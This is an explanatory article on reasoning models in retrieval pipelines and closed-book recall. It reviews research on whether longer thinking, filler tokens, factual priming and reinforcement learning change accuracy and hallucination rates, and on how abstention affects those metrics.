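# Reasoning Models as Evidence Filters and Answer Checkers: Does Longer Deliberation Improve Factual Accuracy?

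## How the pipeline works and how its errors are counted

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). In doing so, it stores many facts in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These facts are its parametric knowledge, and a model that answers without search or documents is answering closed-book. Closed-book answers are often fluent, specific and false, and such an answer is usually called a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, traced part of the problem to facts that the training text rarely repeats. In a simplified setting, they proved that a model trained only to predict the next token hallucinates at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The model makes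 few errors on capital cities, which appear often in the text, but if a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, it should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fills such gaps by searching for relevant documents and giving the model what it finds, so the facts can be newer or more specialised than those in the model's weights. In their survey *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) also list easier tracing of answers among the benefits. But some of the retrieved documents may be irrelevant, and Yan, Gu and colleagues warned in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) that these can make a model's factual errors worse.

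This has led to interest in putting a reasoning model between the search and the final response. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate text, its reasoning trace, before it answers. Here it discards poor passages, works out intermediate answers and checks them before the user sees anything. This uses test-time compute, meaning computation done while answering. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025) classes RAG as another way of using more test-time compute, since a prompt full of documents takes longer to process. Whether the extra computation reduces false answers depends on what each stage does and on what counts as a false answer.

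### Making a model think longer

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested fourteen reasoning models, using three controls on thinking length because the models do not all offer the same one.

The simplest way to control how much a model thinks is to set an effort level, such as low, medium or high. The level influences the amount of thinking but doesn't fix the number of tokens. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Steering thinking*, Claude models skip thinking on simple tasks at "low", almost always think at the default "high", and have no limit on thinking depth at the top level. Two questions at the same effort level may therefore get very different amounts of thought.

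Zhao and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 models reasoning budgets of 256 to 2,048 tokens and found that the small budgets often cut the reasoning off before it was complete. Some of the gain from a larger budget therefore comes only from letting the model finish. Token budgets are also going out of use for some models. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 return an error when a request sets a fixed budget and take an effort level instead, so nobody can rerun the older budget experiments on them unchanged.

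The third control, budget forcing, comes from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It requires access to the text as the model writes it. To shorten the thinking, the experimenter inserts the marker that ends it, and the model gives its best answer so far. To lengthen the thinking, the experimenter suppresses that marker each time it appears and appends the word "Wait". In the paper's example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop. After "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets three. On thirty problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, forcing raised the model's score from 50% to 57%, or two more problems solved. The gains flattened out at about six interventions, and too many interventions could send the model into loops.

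Later work suggests caution about this method. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most of the apparent benefit to the shortened runs. Cutting thinking off lowers scores, so a curve drawn from short to long slopes upward even if appending "Wait" adds little. After "Wait", models mostly repeated their earlier answers, and on some problems they switched back and forth between answers. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) appends "Wait" until the trace reaches a target number of tokens. In both uses the experimenter overrides the model's own stopping point, so the results may not carry over to a model that learned during training to vary how long it thinks.

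### One question through the pipeline

"Which river flows through Franz Kafka's birthplace?" is a multi-hop question because answering it takes two steps, or hops. The first is to find that Kafka was born in Prague, and the second is to find that the Vltava flows through Prague. A current model would know both facts, but the steps are the same for obscure ones.

The system first searches its documents, which have been split into chunks, and fetches the chunks closest to the question. A reranker may then reorder them by relevance. Suppose the search returns a Kafka biography, an essay on *The Trial*, and a guide to towns on the Danube that mentions Kafka's death in one of them in 1924. Search can remove errors that come from missing knowledge, but it can also add errors. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) calls these "missed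 retrieval", where the chunks lack the needed information, and "low relevance", where they relate only loosely to the question. The Danube guide is an example of low relevance, and it is easy to mistake for a useful source because it mentions both Kafka and a river.

The evidence filter decides which passages reach the later stages. Here it should drop the guide, which contains the most likely wrong answer. Its typical mistake is to drop the biography instead, for example because the chunk is mostly about the novels and gives the birthplace in half a sentence. Later stages cannot recover that evidence unless the system can search again.

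The model works out an intermediate answer, Prague, from what remains, and the system searches again for the river in Prague. Splitting the question this way removes the errors that arise when no single passage contains both facts and the model has to guess the link, but it also introduces a new kind of error. If the intermediate answer is Vienna, the second search will return accurate pages about the Danube, and everything that follows will be wrong even though those pages support it.

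Validation checks an answer against retrieved evidence before the system uses it. The check on "Prague" should happen before the second search, for the reason just given; a check on the river alone would pass the Danube. Validation can catch a claim that came from the weights and that no passage supports. On the other side it may reject a correct answer, for instance if the page found for Prague calls the river by its German name, the Moldau, and the validator reads this as a contradiction. (A model that merely rereads its own reasoning, with no new evidence, is doing something weaker, self-reflection.)

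The last stage is the final response. If the evidence is insufficient, the model can avoid a false answer by abstaining, for example by saying "I don't know". But it can also make mistakes at this stage, either by abstaining on a question the evidence does answer or by adding a detail that no passage contained, such as a length for the river. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Self-RAG* that giving a model relevant passages does not guarantee that its output agrees with them.

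### Where the stages came from

Researchers built versions of these stages before reasoning models were common. Asai and colleagues trained Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters to write short judgements, as special tokens, into their own output. One judgement says whether to search. The others rate whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence just written (fully, partially or not at all), and how useful the response is on a scale of one to five. GPT-4 supplied the example judgements, a critic model learned to imitate them, and the critic then annotated the text on which the final model trained, so no critic has to run at answering time. When Self-RAG retrieves, it drafts a continuation from each passage in parallel and ranks the drafts by

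score = probability of the draft + w₁ × relevance + w₂ × support + w₃ × usefulness

where each of the last three terms uses the probability that the model assigns to the most desirable judgement. An operator who cares about facts can raise w₂. All this happens without any written argument: each judgement is a single token.

Yan and colleagues' Corrective RAG moved the judging to a separate, much smaller model of 0.77 billion parameters, which scores each passage's relevance to the question from −1 to 1. If at least one passage scores above an upper threshold, the system splits the passages into strips of a few sentences, scores the strips and keeps the relevant ones. If every passage scores below a lower threshold, it discards them all and searches the web. Otherwise, it filters the passages this way and also searches the web. Yan and colleagues added this third option because, with only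 the other two, performance depended too heavily on the scorer being right. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that the thresholds for PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure entities, were 0.59 and −0.99, so the system discarded everything only when every passage scored close to the minimum. Yan and colleagues also tried ChatGPT as the judge of relevance, but the small trained scorer did better.

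*Improving Retrieval Augmented Language Model with Self-Reasoning* (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2024; published at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2025) introduced a framework that trains a model to write out its reasoning. In one pass, the model judges whether the retrieved documents are relevant and explains why, quotes key sentences with a reason for each, then writes an analysis and an answer. GPT-4 generated 10,000 training examples, but only 2,000 were used because the rest had bad citations or wrong final answers.

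Xia and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, which give early evidence of what each step contributes. Without the relevance judgement, accuracy on the fact-checking test FEVER fell from 83.9% to 72.2%. Some of that drop is specific to FEVER, where "not enough information" is one of the three possible verdicts and the model gives it at once when every document looks irrelevant. On Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, removing the quoting step did the most damage, lowering accuracy from 41.4% to 37.2%. When Xia and colleagues replaced half of the retrieved documents with documents about a different question, every system they tested got worse, but theirs declined the least.

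Reasoning models later took over these roles. A filter can now consider arguments for and against keeping a passage, with the effort setting limiting how long it reasons. In agentic search, such as Search-o1 (2025), the model generates its own search queries as it reasons. Longer thinking has the same strengths and faults in a filter or validator as in a model answering from memory.

### Accuracy, abstention and two hallucination figures

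Zhao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to grade every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its grades differed from those of human annotators on 2 of 300 sampled cases. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, the hallucination ratio is the share answered incorrectly, and the rest are abstentions.

Many retrieval experiments use a cruder test, exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference answer, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. "The Moldau" would score zero on the Kafka question. Xia and colleagues accept any response that contains the reference answer, which allows for full-sentence answers but would also accept "either the Vltava or the Danube". Gains measured in these different ways are not directly comparable.

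Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 30. Its accuracy is 40% and its hallucination ratio is 30%. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book benchmark of 6,000 questions, computes a "hallucination rate" differently, by dividing the wrong answers by all the questions the model did not answer correctly. Here that is 30 out of 60, or 50%. (The benchmark also has a class for partly correct answers, which count only in the denominator.) The ratio estimates how often a user will meet a false answer, while the AA-Omniscience rate estimates how often the model gives a false answer when it fails to give the right one. The AA-Omniscience rate can therefore rise even when the model improves. If the model correctly answered 20 of the questions it had abstained on and nothing else changed, the hallucination ratio would stay at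 30% but the AA-Omniscience rate would rise to 75%.

Accuracy alone doesn't show any of this. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports 24% accuracy for the older o4-mini and 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, whereas gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong. Accuracy can also fall when a safeguard reduces errors. Kalai and colleagues had four frontier models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the same model judged the two answers inconsistent. Errors fell for all four models, but accuracy fell too because some of the discarded answers were right.

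Abstention can also distort results, and the prompt alone can greatly change how often a model abstains. When Zhao and colleagues told models to answer only if sure, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of the questions, and the researchers dropped the instruction for those two models. Some papers, including *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), count appropriate abstentions toward accuracy. On that paper's 100-question stress test, where abstaining is always the right response, a model that never answered would score 100%. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both matched the reference descriptions 38.80% of the time, but their hallucination rates were 30.00% and 58.67%, respectively, because Llama declined more often.

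Longer thinking can shift the same balance. Let it turn 10 of the 30 abstentions in the earlier example into 3 correct answers and 7 wrong ones:

| | Before | After longer thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct / wrong / abstained | 40 / 30 / 30 | 43 / 37 / 20 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 43% |
| Hallucination ratio | 30% | 37% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 50% | 65% |
| Correct minus wrong | 10 | 6 |

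A paper that reported only the accuracy row would show an improvement. The last row is the benchmark's Omniscience Index, which adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for abstentions. The one-point penalty is arbitrary, and Kalai and colleagues show how to vary it. If a wrong answer loses L points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). The ten new answers were right 30% of the time, so giving them was better than abstaining only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.43 points.

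## How thinking helps a model recall facts it has stored

Thinking clearly helps with the Kafka question, because the model has to find Prague before it can look for the river. It can also help with single-hop questions, which need only one fact, such as "What year was Mary Engle Pennington inducted into the National Inventors Hall of Fame?" There is nothing to deduce here, and thinking shouldn't be able to supply the year if it isn't in the model's weights. But models often fail to produce facts that their weights hold, and thinking recovers some of them.

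### Stored facts that a model fails to produce

A model can answer wrongly because a fact is missing from its weights (an empty shelf) or because it can't recall a fact stored there (a lost key). *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two causes using only the model's behaviour, since outsiders can't inspect the weights of most commercial models.

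A fact counts as *encoded* if the model can reproduce it when prompted with text similar to the training text that probably contained it. For example, Wikipedia's article on the Scottish band Love and Money lists three founders from an earlier band, Friends Again, and then the bassist, Bobby Paterson. One prompt gives the model the article up to the word "bassist" to continue, and another gives it the same context followed by a direct question. The model responds to each prompt eight times with thinking switched off. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to either prompt are correct.

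A fact counts as *known* only if the model can also answer four ordinary questions about it without the article: two wordings of the direct question (who was the bassist?) and two of the reverse question (which band did Paterson form with three members of Friends Again?). The model must answer each question correctly more than half the time. Asking the questions with thinking off and then on shows which facts become known only with thinking.

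Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. Frontier models such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% of them without thinking. The table shows four of the models. Every column but the last gives a percentage of all facts. The last column covers only the encoded facts that the model did not know without thinking, and gives the share that it knew with thinking.

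| Model | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known either way | Not encoded | Share of lost facts that thinking recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.9 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.8 | 64% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 8.9 | 42% |
| Gemma3-27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.6 | 21% |

Models trained to think used thinking to recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues prompted Gemma 3, which had no such training, to reason before answering, and it recovered a far smaller share.

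The definitions account for part of the gap between encoded and known facts. A fact counts as encoded after one success out of two, but as unknown after one failure out of four. In the larger models, 40–50% of the failures were on the reverse questions only, so a user who asked the direct question would have got the right answer for many of the "lost" facts. The grading also leaves out responses that are neither right nor wrong, including refusals, so these percentages cannot be converted into hallucination ratios.

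Missing knowledge would not explain the pattern of recall failures. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. But without thinking, it could recall 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Thinking added 20.1 points on the rare facts and 11.3 on the popular ones. Thinking also helped with reverse questions, where GPT-5 scored about 9 points lower than on direct questions without thinking and 2 points lower with it. The reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognise answers they had failed to produce.

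These gains could have explanations other than better recall. In most of the models trained to think, thinking also raised the number of questions that the model got right nearly every time. More varied responses could make one of the eight happen to be right, but variety alone could not produce this increase. (In Gemma 3, prompted reasoning led to more questions with at least one right answer but fewer with consistently right ones.) The model might also infer the answer from other facts, but thinking recovered only about 5–20% of the facts that a model had not encoded. That evidence is less decisive because, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge, a model that lacks a fact may also lack the neighbouring facts from which it could infer it.

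A different kind of experiment, reported in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), also points to recall. The researchers gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer, often just a few letters, and let them continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token lowered accuracy. Some corrections could be lucky guesses, since the right token is a clue, but the same models could also solve most of the corrected questions in samples of their own reasoning. They rarely found the right first token unaided, because they favored the wrong start they had already chosen. Thinking may help partly because it happens before that choice.

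### Switching reasoning on and off

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* shows that thinking recovers stored facts, but the paper does little to explain how. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this question in three models that can run with reasoning on or off: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference in the answers comes from the reasoning, not from what the model has stored.

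The questions came from two closed-book sets of 1,000 each: SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up subset of SimpleQA, and a sample of EntityQuestions. The EntityQuestions sample uses four question templates, which cover a product's maker, a work's author, a musician's record label and a person's spouse.

Accuracy on one answer is a poor guide to what a model could recall, since the right answer may turn up only occasionally. Gekhman and colleagues therefore used pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model gives n answers to a question and c of them are correct, the estimate is

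pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen answers are wrong. Suppose 5 of 100 answers are correct. Then pass@1 is 5%, pass@10 is about 42% and pass@100 is 100%. A user who sees a single answer still has only a 5% chance of getting the right one, so a high pass@k shows that the model can reach a fact, and says little about how often it will.

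With up to 100 samples per question, reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions. In some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled. The gap often widened as k grew. If reasoning had only made fairly likely answers more likely, sampling many times without reasoning would have caught up, but it did not within 100 samples.

Gekhman and colleagues also checked whether the gain came from the few questions that need several steps. About 90% of SimpleQA-Verified questions are single-hop, and the benefit was no larger on questions labelled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning. These estimates are rough because there were few such questions, and for Gemini-2.5-Pro the benefit on them could be zero. In relative terms, the weakest of the three models gained most from reasoning and the strongest gained least. If that trend continues, newer models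 may gain less because they already recall more without reasoning.

All this compares some thinking with none, and it doesn't follow that still longer thinking keeps helping.

### Extra computation without any content

One explanation for the gain is that the reasoning trace might help by giving the model more computation, whatever words it contains. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how much work it can do before it answers. Each extra token gives it another pass, and later tokens can use the results of earlier ones.

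To test this on Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gekhman and colleagues replaced each reasoning trace with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. The model then answered with only this filler as its reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, 20.6% of single answers were correct with reasoning switched off and 26.2% with the filler. On EntityQuestions, the share rose from 45.7% to 55.4%.

Gekhman and colleagues also tested the model with the filler phrase written only once and reasoning mode still on, because the model might do better in that mode just from having had more training in it. The longer filler did consistently better, so the extra length is the likely cause. On the Pennington question, for example, the model answered 2019 without reasoning. With its real trace it gave the correct year, 2018, even though the trace contained no useful facts, only a restatement of the question and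 a plan to search the web, which it could not do. It also answered 2018 after the long filler, but not after the single phrase.

On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of adding filler grew until the input was about 2,048 tokens long and declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Gekhman and colleagues measured the benefit as the average percentage gain in pass@k, weighted toward larger k. By this measure, no length of filler helped as much as real reasoning.

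For a single answer, however, filler works almost as well as ordinary reasoning. On slightly smaller versions of the same two question sets, ordinary reasoning scored 27.9% and 56.9%, about 1.5 points above filler. Filler therefore seems to account for most of the gain in single-answer accuracy, and the content of the trace matters more for reaching answers that the model rarely gives.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found a similar effect in DeepSeek V3, a model without special training for reasoning. The researchers asked it questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and put meaningless dots or counting sequences between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% with 100 to 500 filler items, but the benefit faded when the filler was very long. Filler placed before the question had no effect, which is consistent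 with the model using the space to work on the question.

Brauer and colleagues also looked at the model's internal state over the filler and could read the intermediate numbers there. When they copied that state from one question's run into another's, the model sometimes gave the first question's answer (13% of the time with 100 dots). This is good evidence that the model computes over filler, but weaker evidence about recall, because these questions also need addition. When the model answered incorrectly in a version with two facts to add, its internal state often contained both numbers but not their sum. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained nothing from filler on the addition questions.

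### Recalling one fact by way of others

Traces for single-hop questions list candidate answers, describe possible searches, and mention facts related to the question, but they rarely contain a chain of deductions. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts make the answer easier to retrieve, much as thinking about a holiday can bring back the name of the hotel. They call this factual priming.

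Gemini-2.5-Pro extracted the facts from each trace as a short list. One filter then removed facts that only restated the question, and another removed facts that gave away either the true answer or the answer the model had settled on. Without the second filter, the model could have read its own conclusion from the list.

Gemini-2.5-Flash then answered again, either with the list in place of its trace or with reasoning switched off and the list in the prompt. In both cases it did much better than with meaningless filler of about the same length, so the extra computation cannot explain the whole effect. The short list restored most of the pass@k gain from reasoning. On EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with the list worked as well as full reasoning and used far fewer tokens.

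One of the questions was "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" The model answered Jitari Malla without reasoning, but when it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and correctly gave Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. Gekhman and colleagues then extracted the facts from its reasoning, removed the one naming the tenth king, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning off. The model again answered Birendra. When they replaced the facts with filler, it answered Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, who was the seventh king.

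The example is easy to follow, but listing nine kings in order lets the model continue a sequence, which is close to the step-by-step work that single-hop questions are supposed to exclude. The gain on the EntityQuestions sample is better evidence because most of its questions, such as who wrote a given book, have no sequence to continue.

The lists may also leak the answer. The main filter allowed a fact to mention the answer as long as it did not connect it to the question, and a name in a short list is an obvious guess. When Gekhman and colleagues removed every mention of the answer, the benefit shrank but stayed well above that of filler. Some of the benefit may therefore come from including the right name, and some from the surrounding facts.

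Related facts may help most when they lead towards the answer in an orderly way. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, tested models on medical codes. To identify code 57.95, for instance, a reasoning model tends to recall the chapter, then the range from 57.0 to 57.99, then the procedure itself, which is replacing a urinary catheter. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, beat the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 by 23.7 percentage points when both received the bare question. When the prompt told them to work down through the hierarchy, the gap fell to 7.5 points. The non-reasoning model evidently had much of the knowledge and lacked the habit of working towards it. (Released models like these differ in more than their reasoning training, so the remaining gap is hard to interpret.)

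### False facts inside the trace

A model that primes itself with facts from its own memory can also prime itself with false ones. Gekhman and colleagues checked how often a false fact goes with a wrong answer. They took 100 reasoning traces for each question, or "hundreds of thousands" in total (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026, *Thinking to recall*). They then had Gemini-2.5-Flash check each fact extracted from the traces with a search engine. They called a trace "clean" if all its facts were correct and "hallucinated" if at least one was false, and left out traces that had no facts or whose facts the checker could not settle.

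| Share of traces ending in a correct answer | Clean traces | Traces with a false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Part of this gap reflects how hard the questions are. A question about an obscure author will produce more invented facts and more wrong answers, even if the invented facts do not cause the wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question, using only questions with at least ten of each. They plotted the accuracy of the hallucinated traces against that of the clean ones and fitted a line. The slope should be 1 if false facts made no difference, but it was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

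The difference persists but is much smaller when the question is the same. In the pooled EntityQuestions figures, hallucinated traces were right less than half as often as clean ones. If the fitted line runs close to the origin, its slope of 0.86 means they were right about 86% as often on the same question. Even that may overstate the effect, because measured accuracies are noisy with as few as ten traces in a group. Noise in the horizontal variable flattens a fitted line even where there is no real difference.

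The comparison also doesn't show that the false fact causes the wrong answer. An early mistake in the trace, such as confusing two people with similar names, could cause both. Inserting false facts into otherwise good traces would test this directly. The checker may also have marked some obscure but true facts as false, because it was told to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it. Gekhman and colleagues checked only 20 of its verdicts by hand, and all 20 were right.

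If clean traces lead to correct answers more often, a system could generate several traces and keep only the clean ones. Gekhman and colleagues simulated this with their existing traces. For each question, they calculated the chance of a correct answer when drawing at random from different groups of traces.

| Traces to draw from | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All traces | 27.9% | 56.9% |
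| Traces that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Traces that state only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

On SimpleQA-Verified, about two thirds of the gain came from choosing traces that stated any facts, which can be done without checking whether the facts are correct. Requiring them to be correct added another 1.1 points on that benchmark and 1.4 on EntityQuestions.

These are estimates of what selection could achieve, not results from a working system. The simulation excludes questions where one of the groups was empty, 25 in one set and 39 in the other. A real system would have to abstain on such questions or fall back on a trace that failed the check. It would also need to generate several traces per question and search for every fact in each. The answers would no longer be purely closed-book, and a system with a search engine could often look up the answer directly. Checking claims during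 reasoning makes more sense in a pipeline that already has the evidence.

### Training models to recall better

Most reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The tasks are typically mathematics and programming, which may not teach a model much about searching its own memory. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found signs of this in four models. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised their scores on two closed-book question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, by 0.8 points on average, but lowered three of the four models' scores in mathematics. Apparently the models already reasoned about as well as they could in mathematics, while their default reasoning about facts had some room for improvement. Switching reasoning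 off had a much larger effect, lowering scores by 6.9 points on average in the three models where they could test it.

Ma and Hewitt then trained one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, on TriviaQA questions, with a reward for correct final answers and no guidance on how to reason. Its score on TriviaQA rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Scores on other datasets rose less, from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions and from 25.5% to 27.6% on the multi-hop HotpotQA. For these scores, another model picked out the part of each response that answered the question, and that part counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. Under exact match, the TriviaQA gain looks much larger, at 27.1 points, probably because the model also learned to give answers in the expected form.

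The trained model's traces were slightly longer, averaging 107 tokens instead of 94, but they did not look better reasoned. The trained model often just stated the right answer earlier. It is therefore unclear whether the training improved the reasoning or made the facts easier to recall directly.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the second view in *Beyond Reasoning*. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer without reasoning first, and removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training. The training raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on Natural Questions from 30.2% to 46.4%. Prompting the original models to reason step by step also helped, but inconsistently and by much less.

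The pass@k results suggest that this training mostly made the models more likely to give answers they could already produce. After training, one or two samples often did as well as 16 or 32 had before, but the models without this training usually produced the same facts when given 256 samples. If training can make stored facts this much easier to produce, models could need less thinking on simple questions and so use fewer tokens.

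The models might instead have learned new facts from the training questions. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on facts that appeared to be absent from its original training text, then tested it on different kinds of facts, which were common in such text but which the model had never answered correctly. Reinforcement learning raised its score on these from 0% to 10.1%, compared with about 1% for ordinary training on the correct answers. Repeatedly sampling the model's own answers and training on the right ones worked almost as well, at 9.6%. The gains seem to depend on training the model on its own fresh attempts. Even so, the model still could not recall about nine in ten of these facts.

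Models can also be trained to write down useful related facts. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for writing linking facts that helped a second, fixed model answer correctly, then trained the first model to answer by itself. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way averaged 33.1% on three multi-hop question sets, compared with 27.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning with reasoning. The model was also given a few retrieved facts as cues, excluding any that contained the answer, so the result applies more directly to a pipeline with incomplete evidence than to closed-book recall.

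Training for recall has achieved very little on the hardest questions. Ma and Hewitt's model went from 3.5% to 4.1% on SimpleQA, which is not a statistically significant difference, and in Yang and colleagues' experiments one model improved slightly while the other two got slightly worse. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the model sometimes produces, and models of this size almost never answer a SimpleQA question correctly.

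## When longer thinking stops helping and adds false answers

Thinking helps a model recall facts, but most of the benefit may come from the first few hundred tokens. Zhao and colleagues had fourteen reasoning models answer closed-book questions, first after brief thinking and then after longer thinking. With longer thinking, most models were no more accurate, and several gave more false answers.

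The researchers used 800 questions from SimpleQA and 600 from FACTS Parametric, which covers things people commonly look up, such as the "highest hockey stadium in india". They also used all 824 questions in FRAMES, many of which require combining several facts ("What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?"). They ran the experiments between June 2025 and March 2026 on models released in 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

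### Results by model family

The table shows changes in percentage points as thinking got longer. The distilled models in the last row are small models trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's output.

| Models | How thinking grew | Accuracy | Hallucination ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, gpt-oss-20b | Low to high effort | No consistent gain. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3–5 on FRAMES at medium effort and nothing more at high | On SimpleQA, up 9 for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b |
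| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Budget of 256 to 2,048 tokens | Up over 6 on SimpleQA by 1,024 tokens, then flat | Flash up over 5 on all three sets. Pro mixed, with a fall on FRAMES |
| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4 | Budget of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens | Up less than 2 | Little or no reduction |
| xAI: Grok-3 mini | Low to high effort | No consistent gain | Down 4.4 on SimpleQA, 8.0 on FACTS Parametric and 1.7 on FRAMES |
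| Three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | "Wait" appended up to 12 times | Fluctuated | No benefit, except for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, down over 12 on SimpleQA and about 8 on the others |

Accuracy barely changed even when models thought much longer. At high effort, o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens as at low effort, but its accuracy was almost the same on all three sets. Only the two Gemini models improved consistently, largely because the smallest budgets had cut their reasoning short. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had the largest drop in false answers, but it still gave more of them than Qwen3-8B.

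The prompt told most of the models to answer only when sure. Without that instruction, Qwen3-8B got more than 90% of SimpleQA questions wrong, and o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each got more than 70% wrong. Longer thinking didn't consistently lower those error rates either.

Extra errors might be acceptable if they came with enough extra correct answers, so Zhao and colleagues also computed an F-score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones. If c% of answers are correct and i% are wrong, it equals 2c/(100 + c + i). GPT-5's F-score on SimpleQA stayed at about 52% while its reasoning grew tenfold. This measure is fairly lenient towards guessing. At a score of 52%, answering a question instead of declining it raises the expected score if the chance of being right exceeds about 26%. Even so, only the Gemini models' scores clearly improved with longer reasoning.

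### Willingness to answer

The hallucination ratio is the share of questions that a model attempts multiplied by its error rate on those attempts, so it can rise even if the model's recall is unchanged. To see where the changes came from, Zhao and colleagues compared each model's answers to the same question at two levels of thinking and picked out the questions where exactly one answer was false.

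When gpt-oss-20b went from low to high effort on SimpleQA, 95.0% of its new errors were on questions it had declined at low effort, and the other 5% were on questions it had answered correctly. On the other two question sets, more than 85% of its new errors were on questions it had previously declined.

The reverse happened when errors fell. Of the false answers that Grok-3 mini gave on SimpleQA at low effort and avoided at high effort, 93.1% became abstentions and only about 7% became correct answers. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 88.8% became abstentions. Users would see fewer false answers but wouldn't learn many more facts.

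These percentages leave out questions that moved from abstention to a correct answer, so they don't show how often the new attempts were right. But overall, the hallucination ratio of gpt-oss-20b rose by 25 points on SimpleQA without a consistent gain in accuracy, so most of the new attempts must have been wrong. Random sampling would also change some answers between two runs at the same effort, but those changes would go in both directions and could hardly add up to 25 points.

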